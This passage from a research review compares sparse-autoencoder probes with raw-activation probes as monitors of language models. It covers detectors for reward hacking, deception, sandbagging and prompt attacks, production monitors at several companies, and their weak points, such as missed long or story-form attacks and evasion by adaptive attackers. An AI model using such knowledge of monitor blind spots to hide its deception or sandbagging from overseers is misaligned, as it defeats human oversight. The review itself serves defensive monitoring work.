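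Wilhelm and colleagues trained SAEs with 8,000 features on the last four layers, compressed the features with principal component analysis, and fitted a logistic regression to tell the two versions apart. The monitor gives every token a probability and averages these over the tokens and layers. They tested it on versions they hadn't used to fit it, whose training data contained 5% to 90% reward-hacking examples. With GPT-4o's judgments of the answers as the correct labels, the monitor's F1 scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.95.

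This suggests that activations contain a usable signal of reward hacking, but the paper doesn't compare the monitor with a raw-activation probe, so it can't show that the SAE helped. The compression step also mixes the features, so they lose the descriptions that would make them readable. Because the training labels record which version of the model wrote the text, the monitor may partly detect traces of the fine-tuning instead of individual acts of reward hacking.

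Mallagundla and Patel (2026), in *Train on prefill, monitor at decode*, compared sparse autoencoder features with raw activations on a less dangerous problem. Their monitor labels each token of a response with one of seven business topics, such as legal or financial, so that a company can notice when its assistant drifts off topic. They used two small Gemma 3 models and 10,000 synthetic conversations. For each token, the monitor reads 150 features from each of ten layers and passes them to a small network that can also use earlier tokens. They trained three types of network on the features and the same three types on the raw activations of the same layers, so that both inputs had the same ways of combining tokens.

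Monitors on raw activations needed networks several times larger to match the performance of monitors on SAE features. Mallagundla and Patel conclude that the benefit of the SAE is a monitor whose size doesn't grow with the language model. But that size can't include the SAE's encoder, which needs one weight per activation dimension for every feature it computes. An operator who wants to save computation should count both the monitor and the encoder.

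## Do sparse autoencoder probes hold up on data unlike their training data?

Most comparisons have found that raw-activation probes hold up at least as well as SAE probes under distribution shift, and often better, although SAE probes do better in some cases. Earlier work at Anthropic had suggested that SAE probes might cope better with unfamiliar data. If they did, an operator might accept slightly worse results from them on familiar data.

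### The argument for robustness

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that their own tests went against the case for SAE probes, which they had previously found convincing. In setting out that case, they argue that a probe with enough training data learns to ignore coincidences in individual examples. Its performance on data unlike its training data therefore depends on how much it relies on the true signal, meaning patterns that still hold in the new data, instead of spurious correlations.

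A raw-activation probe can combine many weak cues, such as punctuation, tone and sentence length, while an SAE probe with five features can use only five patterns. Smith and colleagues assumed that harmful intent is a fairly simple combination of concepts such as danger, violence and profanity, and that the SAE has one or a few features for each. A probe limited to a few features should then rely on those features rather than on coincidental patterns in the training data.

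The training labels determine which features a sparse autoencoder probe uses. Suppose a feature for weapons is active in 90% of harmful training prompts and 5% of harmless ones, while a feature for formal English is active in 95% and 5%. A probe limited to one feature would use formal English and get an AUROC of 0.95. If half the prompts in each class are in formal English during deployment, the probe's AUROC falls to 0.5. The weapons feature would still get 0.925 if it were active at the same rates as in training, and the AUROC of a probe that used both features would fall less.

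The tests described here concern shifts not designed to defeat the probe, such as a change of language or data source. Deliberate evasion is a separate problem. Bricken and colleagues showed that an attacker can fool both SAE probes and raw-activation probes. Fomin (2026) points out in *When Benchmarks Lie* that a probe that does well on unfamiliar datasets may still fail against an attacker who adapts to it.

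### New languages and formats

The best result for SAE probes comes from Bricken and colleagues' bioweapons classifiers. They translated one of their synthetic test sets into languages such as Korean and Hebrew and converted some of it to base64, which represents data as letters, digits and a few symbols. On these prompts, the SAE probe had an AUROC of 0.96 and the raw-activation probe 0.90, a larger gap than on the original test set.

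In one example, a biology student asks about the long-term complications of pneumonia. The raw-activation probe classified the question differently depending on whether the student wrote it normally or in text-message shorthand. The SAE probe correctly labelled it harmless in both forms.

This is evidence of robustness, but it is limited. The extra biology texts in the SAE's training data may have given it unusually good features for this subject, and an attention probe on raw activations might have narrowed the gap. Translation mainly changes the form of a request, while prompts written by people may differ from synthetic ones in both form and content. On the "human" test set, the raw-activation probe for Claude 3 Sonnet did slightly better than the SAE probe. Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, faced a similar shift from synthetic to real text when it put SAE probes into production.

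Kantamneni and colleagues tested more kinds of shift, using eight of their datasets:

- For three datasets about historical figures, they altered the way the names were written or substituted cartoon characters.
- For three datasets about whether a text contains a certain phrase, such as "living room", they changed the language.
- For grammar and logical entailment, they used existing test sets that other researchers had designed as more extreme versions of the originals.

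They trained the probes on ordinary data and tested them on 300 shifted examples per dataset. They compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression on raw activations, as in their test with wrong labels. The SAE probe often generalised worse. They ran these tests only on Gemma-2-9B.

The "living room" dataset shows how a seemingly ideal feature can fail. One feature, described as responding to mentions of living rooms or parlours, detected the phrase with an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 on French text. Kantamneni and colleagues had a language model translate "living room" into 15 languages and found that the feature responded most strongly to the English phrase and not at all to the French one. The feature detected an English expression, and the training data gave no reason to prefer a feature for the room itself.

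They also tested whether irrelevant features caused the poor transfer. For three datasets on which the SAE probe transferred badly, they took the eight features that best separated the classes in training. One language model described the features, and another ranked them by relevance, placing lower any that seemed likely to fail after the shift. Keeping only the top-ranked feature raised the AUROC on shifted data by 0.024 for "living room" and 0.052 for entailment. It didn't help with identifying politicians, apparently because that task required several features.

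These gains were much smaller than the losses caused by the shift, so irrelevant features explain only a small part of the problem. The relevant features must also transfer badly. The ranking was also imperfect. On French text, the best of the eight "living room" features scored only 0.65, and it was the one ranked last, whose description mentions scientific experiments and laboratory equipment.

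Other features transfer between languages better than this one. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), which describes a collection of SAEs for Alibaba's Qwen models, reports a test of toxicity detection in 13 languages. Its classifier has no trained weights. It ranks features by how much more often they are active in toxic texts than in clean ones, keeps up to ten, and flags a text if any of these is active on any token. On English text, this rule reached an F1 above 0.90 with models of 1.7 and 8 billion parameters.

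The English features also worked well in many other languages, especially with the larger model, but the transfer was uneven. When features were selected separately for each language, European languages shared more of them with one another than with distant languages. The overlap was greatest in the model's middle layers, so those layers are a sensible place to look for features that transfer.

Gallifant and colleagues found a similar pattern for toxic text in English, Chinese, French, Spanish and Russian. SAE probes worked best when trained on the language they were tested on, and moderately worse when trained on English. Translating the inputs also reduced performance moderately. Tillman and Mossing's SAE probes likewise did poorly when trained on English and tested on other languages. An operator who needs several languages should collect labelled examples in each, instead of relying on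 the features to work across languages.

### Harmful requests in unfamiliar forms

Smith and colleagues designed their study so that SAE probes would have an advantage if the robustness argument was right. The task was to detect harmful intent in prompts to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. A prompt counted as harmful if the user was asking for help with something harmful, whether or not the model would refuse. The training data combined harmful requests from HarmBench, a safety benchmark, with harmless instructions from the Alpaca dataset.

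The shifted test set came from other sources and included a second collection of harmful requests, ordinary chat prompts, and harmless prompts that models often refuse because they look dangerous. Smith and colleagues also altered many prompts, some to disguise a harmful request and others to turn harmful-looking text into material for a harmless task. The alterations in the shifted set differed from those in training, so a probe couldn't succeed by memorising the training ones. There were 4,046 training, 1,014 validation and 3,850 shifted examples.

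The raw-activation probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and about 0.999 on the shifted data. A probe on a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. SAE probes with about 20 features fitted it and did almost perfectly on new examples of the same kind, but they were distinctly worse on the shifted data. Smith and colleagues had predicted that an SAE probe might do slightly worse than a raw-activation probe on familiar data but better on unfamiliar data.

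The limit on the number of features can't be the only cause, because probes on the SAE's full reconstruction of the activation also scored 0.048 lower than the raw-activation probe on the shifted data. The raw-activation probe put about one in a thousand harmful-harmless pairs in the wrong order, compared with about one in twenty for the reconstruction probes. Training the SAE further on chat conversations reduced the gap to 0.039.

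Two things complicate the study's comparison. First, the raw-activation probe left almost no room for improvement, so an SAE probe could at best have tied with it. A harder task would have tested more fairly whether SAE features can help. Second, Smith and colleagues used SAE features to find and remove spurious formatting differences between the harmful and harmless training prompts. Without this clean-up, the raw-activation probe would presumably have learned some of those differences and transferred less well. They think they could have found the differences without SAE features, but the features did contribute to the raw-activation probe's success in this study.

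These results and negative findings from other groups led Smith and colleagues to give less priority to basic research on SAEs. They say their probing results alone would not have been enough for that decision. They also became less sure that an ideal SAE should beat a raw-activation probe under distribution shift, since the SAE could represent spurious correlations as cleanly as the true signal.

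### Leaving out whole datasets

Most of these studies tested only a few shifts between training and test data, so their results depend partly on which shifts they used. Fomin tested prompt-attack detectors more systematically, on 18 datasets containing about 105,000 prompts. The datasets cover harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections, attempts to extract secrets, and ordinary text such as emails. He merged two very similar datasets, then left each of the resulting 17 out of training in turn and tested the probe on it.

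The usual alternative, cross-validation, mixes all the datasets before dividing the prompts into training and test portions. This makes the task too easy, because six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones. A probe that recognises the style of the Enron email collection can label every email from it as harmless without learning anything about attacks. On Llama-3.1-8B, a raw-activation probe had an AUROC of 0.996 in cross-validation but 0.912 on datasets left out of training. Across four models, Fomin reports drops of 8.0 to 16.5 points.

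These drops are for raw-activation probes, so their near-perfect results in ordinary tests don't guarantee robustness either. Performance on a given dataset also varied widely between models. With the default threshold, the probe for Llama detected 98.9% of attacks in a set of injections aimed at AI agents, while the probe for a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model detected none.

SAE features did worse still on Llama, with an AUROC of 0.838. The SAE used an earlier layer than the raw-activation probe. That doesn't explain the result, because raw activations from the earlier layer gave slightly higher accuracy than the later layer did. A small neural network on raw activations did about as badly as the SAE probe, with an AUROC of 0.841. The table shows the percentage of prompts that each linear probe classified correctly in some of the left-out datasets.

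| Dataset left out | Raw activations | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions hidden in emails, code and tables | 63.1 | 26.1 |
| Injections in email text | 71.4 | 58.4 |
| Attempts to extract a password | 79.4 | 65.2 |
| Mixed jailbreaks and ordinary prompts | 69.1 | 76.6 |
| Ordinary emails | 82.6 | 85.7 |
| Unweighted average of all 17 | 80.6 | 76.4 |

The SAE probe was more accurate on nine of the 17 datasets. Its average is lower because it was much less accurate on a few of the others. Without the dataset in the first row, the average gap falls from about 4 points to about 2. The large losses still matter to an operator because they were on indirect attacks and attempts to extract secrets, the kinds of input the monitor is supposed to catch.

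On Gemma-3-27B, the SAE probe classified 76.2% of prompts correctly, compared with 68.3% for the raw-activation probe. This is the clearest recent result in favour of SAE features under distribution shift. But accuracy depends on the threshold, and the raw-activation probe had an AUROC of 0.920 on Gemma, slightly higher than on Llama, where its accuracy was 81.8%. On Gemma, it may therefore have ranked the prompts well but lost accuracy because the default threshold was in the wrong place. On a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, the raw-activation probe was again more accurate, at 83.0% compared with 81.2% for the SAE probe.

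### Do shortcut features explain the losses?

Fomin used the SAE features to look for what he calls shortcuts, meaning features whose usefulness depends on a particular dataset being in the training data. For each feature j he computed

rⱼ = minᵢ (wⱼ without dataset i / wⱼ with all datasets)

Here wⱼ is the feature's weight in the probe. If a feature has a weight of 4 when the probe trains on all the datasets and a weight of 1 when one dataset is left out, r is at most 0.25. A feature that detects attacks in general should keep most of its weight whichever dataset is left out, so its r should be close to 1.

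He counted a feature as a shortcut if r was 0.5 or less. Of the 50 features with the largest weights on each model, 14 were shortcuts on Llama and 22 on Gemma. The count depends heavily on the cut-off. For Llama, it rises from 7 at a cut-off of 0.3 to 28 at 0.7.

Six of the 14 shortcuts on Llama were active at least 1.5 times as often in malicious prompts as in harmless ones, so a simple check of when they are active would have made them look like good attack detectors. One of the six kept only 3% of its weight when a single dataset was left out.

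But removing the shortcuts made almost no difference. On Llama, the average AUROC for left-out datasets with both kinds of prompt fell from 0.867 to 0.866. On Gemma, overall accuracy rose by 0.7 points, far too little to close the gap. Fomin suggests that other features make up for the removed ones, and he doesn't claim that shortcuts cause the poor transfer. David and Fomin repeat this conclusion in their later work on suffixes.

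This is a problem for the robustness argument, because one attraction of SAE probes is that people can inspect their features and delete suspicious ones. Kantamneni and colleagues found the same limitation in their experiment, where deleting irrelevant features gave only small gains.

Information about the dataset may also be hard to separate from information about attacks. A classifier on SAE features identified which of the 18 datasets a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy, compared with 89.1% for one on raw activations. Fomin then removed from the raw activations the 16 directions that best identified the dataset. This lowered the probe's accuracy on left-out datasets by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. The directions that identify a dataset therefore apparently also help to identify attacks.

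### New kinds of deception

Deception is a hard test of transfer because researchers usually train probes on lies they told a model to produce, but want to catch lies that arise in other ways. According to Smith and colleagues, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tried detecting deception with both SAE probes and probes on raw activations, and the raw-activation probes did better.

SAE probes can do worse than raw-activation probes even on familiar lies, so a worse result on unfamiliar lies is not necessarily caused by the change in data. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025), a lie detector on raw activations had an AUROC of 0.993 and one on SAE features had 0.903, with training and test examples drawn at random from the same data. The raw-activation detector also did much better than the SAE detector when the training set was cut from 3,250 examples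 to 300, although a small set of relevant features might have been expected to help the SAE detector in that case.

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, found that raw activations and SAE features from Gemma-2-27B were about equally good for detecting new types of lie. Their tests included models that falsely claimed to be human, concealed that they knew the user's gender, or denied knowing how to do something hazardous.

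A tie between the two kinds of probe is less encouraging if both transfer badly. Moustafa and colleagues ran their wider tests of raw-activation probes on a different model, Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. A logistic regression on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model scored 0.84 on false claims about the model itself but only 0.56 on the concealed gender. It scored 0.13 on denials of hazardous knowledge, so it usually rated honest answers as more deceptive than lies. The activations still contained usable information, because when Moustafa and colleagues asked a follow-up question and trained a new probe on half of each test set, it scored between 0.75 and 1.00 on the other half. The original probes had learned something that separated the training examples but was related to the new lies in a different, or even opposite, way.

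### Choosing directions that transfer

If the information is present, the difficulty may be choosing the right features or directions from the training data alone. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) studied this for answerability, meaning whether a model has the information it needs to answer a question. They searched about 131,000 features of a Gemma 2 model for single features that separated answerable from unanswerable questions in SQuAD, a dataset of questions about short passages. They tested the best ones on other passages, yes-or-no questions, equations with undefined variables, and questions about the ages of real and invented people.

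On SQuAD, the best sparse autoencoder features reached an accuracy of about 0.8, compared with 0.9 for a raw-activation probe. Both were erratic on the other datasets. Both did well on the equations at the later of the two layers tested. Some features matched the raw-activation probe on the other set of passages, and a few did well on the questions about people, where the raw-activation probe did badly. The features that did best on SQuAD did poorly on yes-or-no questions. Combining several features improved accuracy on SQuAD, but on the unfamiliar datasets the combinations did no better than the best single feature.

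Heindrich and colleagues then searched for features on the unfamiliar datasets themselves. At the earlier layer, they found good features for the yes-or-no questions, the equations and the questions about people, but the standard selection method had missed these features when applied to SQuAD. A better selection method may not be enough, though. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) traces SAE failures on new combinations of concepts mainly to inaccurate feature directions.

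In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026), Yoo and Skapars studied which directions to use for deception probes on Llama-3.1-8B. They used principal components, the directions along which the training activations vary most, instead of SAE features. Their experiment still tests the central idea of the robustness argument, that a probe limited to a few well-chosen directions should transfer better.

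Every probe was trained on examples of deceptive roleplay and tested on three other datasets. Two concern a model that conceals insider trading. One covers the model's report, and the other covers its reply when asked to confirm its account. The third dataset concerns sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. The table gives the AUROC on the two harder datasets.

| Directions available to the probe | Insider trading report | Sandbagging |
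|---|---|---|
| Full activation | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Components chosen using test labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |

The last row shows that a small set of directions can transfer well. The probe's weights came only from the roleplay data, but a search chose its components by repeatedly adding the one that most improved the score on the new kind of deception. The search stopped after 8 to 15 components on average. An operator couldn't do this without labelled examples of the new deception, so the row gives an upper limit rather than a fair test result.

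Without such labels, components can be chosen by keeping those with the largest weights in the roleplay probe, but this worked no better than using the full activation. Those components apparently reflected features of the roleplay dataset. The same problem occurs when a sparse SAE probe relies on a feature for formal English instead of one for weapons.

For the middle row, Yoo and Skapars showed a language model the training examples at the two extremes of each of 100 components. The model described the contrast and rated how likely it was to apply to other kinds of deception. They ran this twice and kept the 19 components that got the highest rating it gave in both runs. These components recovered 78% of the possible gain on the insider trading report but only 25% on sandbagging. On the third dataset, the full activation already scored 0.874, which left little room to compare methods.

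Kantamneni and colleagues had tried something similar with SAE features and gained little, but their language model could only choose among eight features already selected using the training labels. A language model that considers a wider set can keep a useful direction that ranks low on the training labels. Yoo and Skapars used only one model and one training dataset, so it is unclear how often this works. With SAE features, the method would also depend on accurate descriptions of the features.

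## What have activation monitors in production shown?

The best evidence for SAE probes outside research datasets comes from Rakuten, which uses them to find personal data in messages to its AI agents. Google's monitors for Gemini and a system that Anthropic built for Claude use raw activations instead. All three had to work on text unlike their training data. Harmful conversations are also rare enough in real traffic for most alarms to be false, a problem that doesn't show up in balanced research datasets.

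### Personal data at Rakuten

Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes how the monitor works. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in the result, though it also published comparisons unfavorable to its own method.

The monitor looks for names, postal addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in English and Japanese messages, so that Rakuten can remove them before processing the messages further. Missing an item is worse than flagging a harmless word, so Goodfire prioritized recall, the share of real items the monitor finds. Goodfire trained the probes only on synthetic messages, to avoid training on customers' personal data.

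The probes read a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, which runs alongside the model that answers the user and processes each message in sections of up to 128 tokens. An SAE with 32,768 features encodes the activations at layer 12, and a classifier labels each token as one of the four kinds of personal data or as none. Max-pooling is unnecessary because each token gets its own label.

On real messages, the SAE probes lost less recall than probes on raw activations. The attention probes' loss was between the two, although Goodfire tried many settings for them. One of the attention probes took SAE features as input, so the features alone don't explain why the SAE probes did better. Rakuten then deployed the SAE probes. Goodfire calls this the first known enterprise use of SAEs to guard a language model.

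The SAE probe reached an F1 of 96% at finding personal data, compared with 51% when Goodfire prompted the same Llama model to do it. Unlike the prompted Llama model, the probe had labelled training examples. Larger models did about as well as the probe when prompted, but cost between 10 times as much (GPT-5 Mini) and 500 times as much (Claude Opus 4.1). These figures support probes in general, since a raw-activation probe on the same Llama model would save about as much money. Rakuten also saves less than it would with a probe that reads the main model's own activations, because it has to run a second model on every message.

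### How much of the gain comes from the SAE?

Goodfire's best probe on SAE features used a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and its best probe on raw activations used XGBoost. To separate the effect of the features from that of the classifier, Goodfire also tested a random forest on raw activations. The SAE probe did better than both raw-activation probes. Decision trees suit SAE features, but Goodfire had also tried logistic regression, which doesn't favor SAE features, and it did worse than XGBoost on raw activations.

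A stronger objection is that a fine-tuned version of DeBERTa, a considerably smaller language model, matched the SAE probes when a detection had to cover exactly the right tokens and beat them when covering half of an item was enough. Goodfire replies that a company can add more probes to a model it already runs at almost no cost, while a fine-tuned model needs retraining for each new category. This is a good reason to use probes, but it applies equally to probes on raw activations.

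The advantage also depended on language. On synthetic test data, SAE probes beat raw-activation probes on Japanese messages and on a mix of Japanese and English, but not on English alone. But when Goodfire deliberately assigned the wrong category to between 1% and 50% of the personal-data tokens, the SAE probes generally did better even in English. Kantamneni and colleagues had found no such benefit from SAE features when they mislabelled whole passages.

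Goodfire was surprised that SAE probes won at all, given the earlier studies, and suggests four reasons:

- The change from synthetic to real messages may be larger than the shifts in earlier tests.
- Its SAE has only 8 features per activation dimension, while most earlier ones had 32. Larger SAEs tend to split a concept into many narrow features, which may generalise worse when the probe has little training data.
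- The probes label individual tokens instead of whole passages.
- Much of the text is in Japanese, which Llama 3.1 8B doesn't officially support.

The English results fit the last explanation. The second is less certain, because the SAE in the Japanese-only test had 32 features per dimension and the probe trained on it still beat the raw-activation probe, though only on synthetic data. Goodfire's experiments don't distinguish between the four explanations, so they don't show whether SAE probes would help with another company's data.

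### Long prompts at Google

Google had difficulty monitoring long prompts. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on short prompts and conversations, then tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens. They made the long prompts by placing a request before, after or between the contents of several code repositories.

An attention probe can miss a harmful request in a long passage because the many other tokens together outweigh it. Suppose the request is 20 tokens long, each of its tokens scores 5, and every other token scores −1. Suppose also that the probe gives each of the request's tokens about 3,000 times the weight of any other token. With 180 other tokens, the request gets more than 99% of the total weight, and the passage scores almost 5. With 900,000 other tokens, the request gets only about 6% of the weight, and the score falls to about −0.6, so the probe classifies the passage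 as harmless.

Kramár and colleagues tried two ways around this. MultiMax replaces the weighted average with the highest token score for each of several sets of learned weights, then adds up the results. The rolling attention probe computes a weighted average within every window of 10 tokens and keeps the highest average. The table shows how some of the designs did on long prompts.

| Probe | Attacks missed (%) | Harmless prompts flagged (%) |
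|---|---|---|
| Average of linear scores | 99.1 | 0.5 |
| Attention | 87.9 | 0.0 |
| MultiMax with 20 sets of weights | 0.0 | 82.1 |
| Rolling attention | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 1.3 | 1.2 |

The MultiMax result shows the risk of taking a maximum over all tokens in a prompt. The longer the prompt, the more likely some harmless token will score high enough to flag it. The rolling probe reduces this risk by averaging over 10 tokens, so that one high-scoring token is no longer enough. Training on long prompts worked about as well but was 22 times as expensive, so Kramár and colleagues chose the rolling probe for further experiments.

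Rolling probes don't suit every task. McKenzie and colleagues introduced a simpler one in an earlier study of high-stakes conversations, where it did worse than probes that used attention or plain averaging. They think this is because the stakes often depend on the whole conversation.

Even with its better architecture, the rolling probe missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns and 42% of attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to detect attacks, missed 14% and 21%, respectively. Kramár and colleagues conclude that a probe needs varied training data as well as a suitable way of combining tokens. Their training set included harmless questions that look like attacks, such as a request to explain how a past data breach happened. They also say their methods do little against attackers who adapt to the monitor.

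Their comparison includes no SAE probes, so it can't show whether SAE features would have helped with long prompts. Rakuten's monitor avoids long inputs by dividing messages into short sections. This works for detecting a phone number, but it could split an attack across sections.

### How many labels does a probe need?

Varied training data requires labels, and each new model needs a new probe. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026), published by Anthropic, tested whether a team can predict a probe's performance before collecting the labels. Wu and Wei trained raw-activation probes on 20 base models (models without chat training) with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using between 32 and a million labels. The six tasks included detecting false statements, jailbreaks and prompt injections. Each dataset consisted of pairs of texts that differed only in the words that decide the label,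 so a probe couldn't succeed by measuring length or recognising a topic.

Wu and Wei measured a probe's error as 1 − AUROC. With plenty of labels, the error levels off at a floor that depends on the size of the model:

floor(N) = A / N^α

Here N is the number of parameters in billions, and A and α are constants fitted to the data. With D labels, the error is

E(N, D) = floor(N) + (0.5 − floor(N)) × B / (B + D√N)

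With no labels, the last fraction is 1 and the error is 0.5, the same as random guessing. As the number of labels D grows, the fraction shrinks towards zero and the error approaches the floor. A larger model has a lower floor and gets close to it with fewer labels, because D is multiplied by √N.

For Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models and the task of detecting false statements, the fitted constants are A = 0.15, α = 0.22 and B = 3,400. These apply to the design that Cunningham and colleagues developed, which reads every layer and scores every token. The formulas then give these values for AUROC:

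| Labels | 7 billion parameters | 72 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| 10,000 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| 100,000 | 0.90 | 0.94 |

On the smaller model, going from 1,000 to 10,000 labels raises the AUROC by 0.18, while the next 90,000 labels add only 0.04. The shared formula is approximate. It gives about 4,800 labels for the smallest model and 400 for the largest to cover half the distance from guessing to the floor. When Wu and Wei fitted each model separately, they got 8,200 and 240.

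The constants differ between model families, tasks and probe designs, so a team has to fit them on smaller models first. Predictions for the next larger model were within 0.02 of the measured error in 72% of cases and within 0.05 in 97%. An inaccuracy of 0.02 matters more for good probes. For a probe with an error of 0.06, it is a third of the error.

The laws can also help in choosing a probe design. A probe that reads one layer at the last token has far fewer weights than the all-layer probe and does better when labels are scarce. For the Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters, the laws predicted that the all-layer probe would overtake the smaller one at 9,300 labels, and in the measurements it did so at about 9,100.

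Wu and Wei's test examples came from the same datasets as the training examples, so their laws don't predict what happens under distribution shift. When the data shifts, the source of the labels can matter more than their number. In a post about their high-stakes study, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues report that probes trained on about 8,000 synthetic examples had an average AUROC of 0.91 on other datasets. Adding 32 labelled examples from the kind of data being monitored raised this to 0.94, and adding 256 raised it above 0.97, which was better than any of the prompted language models they tested.

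### The false-alarm problem

The best probe in the high-stakes study caught 43% of cases at a false-positive rate of 1%. If 100 of a million conversations were harmful, a probe with those rates would raise 43 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones, so about one alarm in 234 would be real.

This problem doesn't appear in the study's six test datasets, which include medical records, mental health discussions and attempts to get harmful answers from a model. McKenzie and colleagues included equal numbers of high-stakes and low-stakes conversations. With 100 of each, the same probe would raise 43 correct alarms and one false alarm.

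Catching more of the harmful conversations would barely raise the share of alarms that are real. Even if the probe caught 55% of them, as the best prompted language model did, only about one alarm in 183 would be real. For half of its alarms to be real, the probe would have to flag no more than about one harmless conversation in 23,000 while still catching 43 harmful ones.

The probe's alarms also need checking because it makes mistakes. It gave a high-stakes label to a question about leaving through an emergency exit to collect a food delivery, but not when McKenzie and colleagues removed the word "emergency". It could also miss a harmful request phrased in ethical language, such as one advocating "responsible money laundering".

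### Adding a second stage

The usual solution is to have the probe screen every conversation and a language model check the ones the probe flags. The operator can then lower the probe's threshold, which matters because the language model can't catch anything the probe misses.

Suppose a lower threshold lets the probe catch 80 of the 100 harmful conversations at a false-positive rate of 5%. The language model then reads 80 harmful and 49,995 harmless conversations, about 5% of all traffic. If it correctly flags 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, the system catches 72 harmful conversations with about 50 false alarms. These rates are illustrative. A real second stage would probably make more mistakes on these conversations than on ordinary ones, because the probe has selected the harmless conversations that look most like harmful ones.

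Builders also have to decide which conversations to pass from the probe to the language model. McKenzie and colleagues passed on those closest to the probe's median score, where the probe was least certain, and averaged the two scores. This makes sense for balanced data, but in the example with 100 harmful conversations in a million, the median conversation is an ordinary harmless one, so a deployed system needs thresholds near the top of the probe's score range. Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds, used the probe's classification for clear cases in either direction, and passed on only those in between. Passing about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using either the probe or Flash alone, though the uncertainty was large.

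Combining probes with language models helps partly because they make different mistakes. In the high-stakes study, adding a language model with 1 billion parameters to the probe improved the results, even though the language model alone did worse than the probe. Cunningham and colleagues likewise found that their probe's scores agreed less with those of a separate language model classifier than two such classifiers agreed with each other.

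One monitoring system for Claude Sonnet 4.5 uses a probe to check every conversation and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. The final score gives the probe a weight of 0.55 and the second model 0.45. In a trial on a month of real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of requests, but this figure doesn't show how many of the flags were correct. The system needed about a fortieth of the computation of an earlier one that ran a language model classifier on everything. People paid to attack it made about 198,000 attempts and found one serious weakness.

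OpenAI uses the same order to check its own models for misaligned behaviour during internal use. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first layer and a model-based reviewer as the second, followed by automated investigation and human response.

A second stage that reads only text may be less suitable for catching a model's misbehaviour than for catching harmful requests. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If the evidence of misbehaviour is in the activations but not in the text, the second stage could dismiss a correct alarm from the probe.

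## Does sparsity help in high-dimensional activation spaces?

In theory, SAE features can greatly reduce the number of labelled examples a probe needs, even though an SAE has many more features than the activation has dimensions. This requires the concept to be a simple function of a few features the SAE has learned. The weak results of SAE probes suggest that this condition often fails, or that raw-activation probes need fewer labels than the theory allows for.

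### How many examples a probe needs

Suppose a label depends on only r of D features. *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance* (Ng, 2004) proves that logistic regression with an L1 penalty can then nearly match the best classifier on those r features, using a number of examples that grows only logarithmically with D. The number also grows with r, but the proof doesn't give a tight rate. *Robust 1-bit compressed sensing and sparse logistic regression* (Plan and Vershynin, 2012) shows that about r·log D examples are enough for a closely related method if the inputs follow a normal distribution.

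With r = 10 and D = 16,384, r·log D is about 97. An SAE with 34 million features would raise this only to about 173, so the size of the SAE matters little. Both figures leave out constants, so neither is the number of labels an operator should collect.

The usual raw-activation probe has no such guarantee. Ng calls a method rotationally invariant if rotating all the training and test inputs in the same way doesn't change its predictions. Logistic regression with an L2 penalty has this property, as do ordinary neural networks and any method that starts with principal component analysis. These methods treat all directions alike, so they can't benefit when only a few axes matter. Ng proved that for every such method, there is a problem with only one relevant feature where the number of examples needed grows in proportion to the number of dimensions. Again ignoring constants, this gives 4,096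 for an activation with 4,096 dimensions, compared with the earlier figure of 97.

Ng also ran an experiment with 100 examples, one relevant feature and up to 1,000 features in total. As the number of irrelevant features grew, the error stayed low with an L1 penalty, but with an L2 penalty it quickly approached 50%, the same as guessing.

An L1 penalty on a raw-activation probe wouldn't give the same benefit, because a concept's direction usually involves most of the raw dimensions. The SAE learns a new set of features from unlabelled text, and the concept may involve only a few of them.

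However, 4,096 is a worst case. Ng notes that some rotationally invariant methods work well in very high dimensions if the gap between the classes is wide compared with the spread of the data. Many concepts seem to have such a gap in a model's activations, since Kantamneni and colleagues' raw-activation probes, trained on at most 1,024 examples, were nearly perfect on almost half of the listed datasets. Sparsity can't greatly reduce the number of labels needed for tasks this easy.

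### Detecting harm without harmful examples

The strongest recent support for sparsity comes from Chen and colleagues at ETH Zürich, who use a different kind of detector. Their method, anomaly detection, learns what safe data look like and flags anything unusual, so it needs no harmful examples for training. However, it tends to work badly in high-dimensional spaces.

Chen and colleagues argue that a property they call local sparsity makes the problem easier. It means that a safe input and all the safe inputs with similar SAE features together activate, on average, far fewer different features than the total number available. Ordinary sparsity doesn't guarantee this. If 100 similar inputs each had 100 active features, they would activate 10,000 different features together if they shared none, but might activate only 200 if they shared most of them.

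Their simpler algorithm, FreqMask-KM, has four steps:

1. Encode the activation at the last token of the model's response with an SAE of 16,384 features.
2. Divide the safe responses into 50 to 200 clusters with similar features, and compute the average of each cluster.
3. Keep only the features that are active most often across all the safe data. Chen and colleagues call this selection a mask. It contains 400 features for Llama 3 8B and 25 for Gemma 4 26B.
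4. For a new response, find the nearest cluster and add up the differences between the response's masked features and the cluster's average.

For example, with a three-feature mask, a cluster average of (2, 0.5, 0) and a new response with values (5, 0.5, 1) give a score of 3 + 0 + 1 = 4. The detector flags the response if the score exceeds a threshold.

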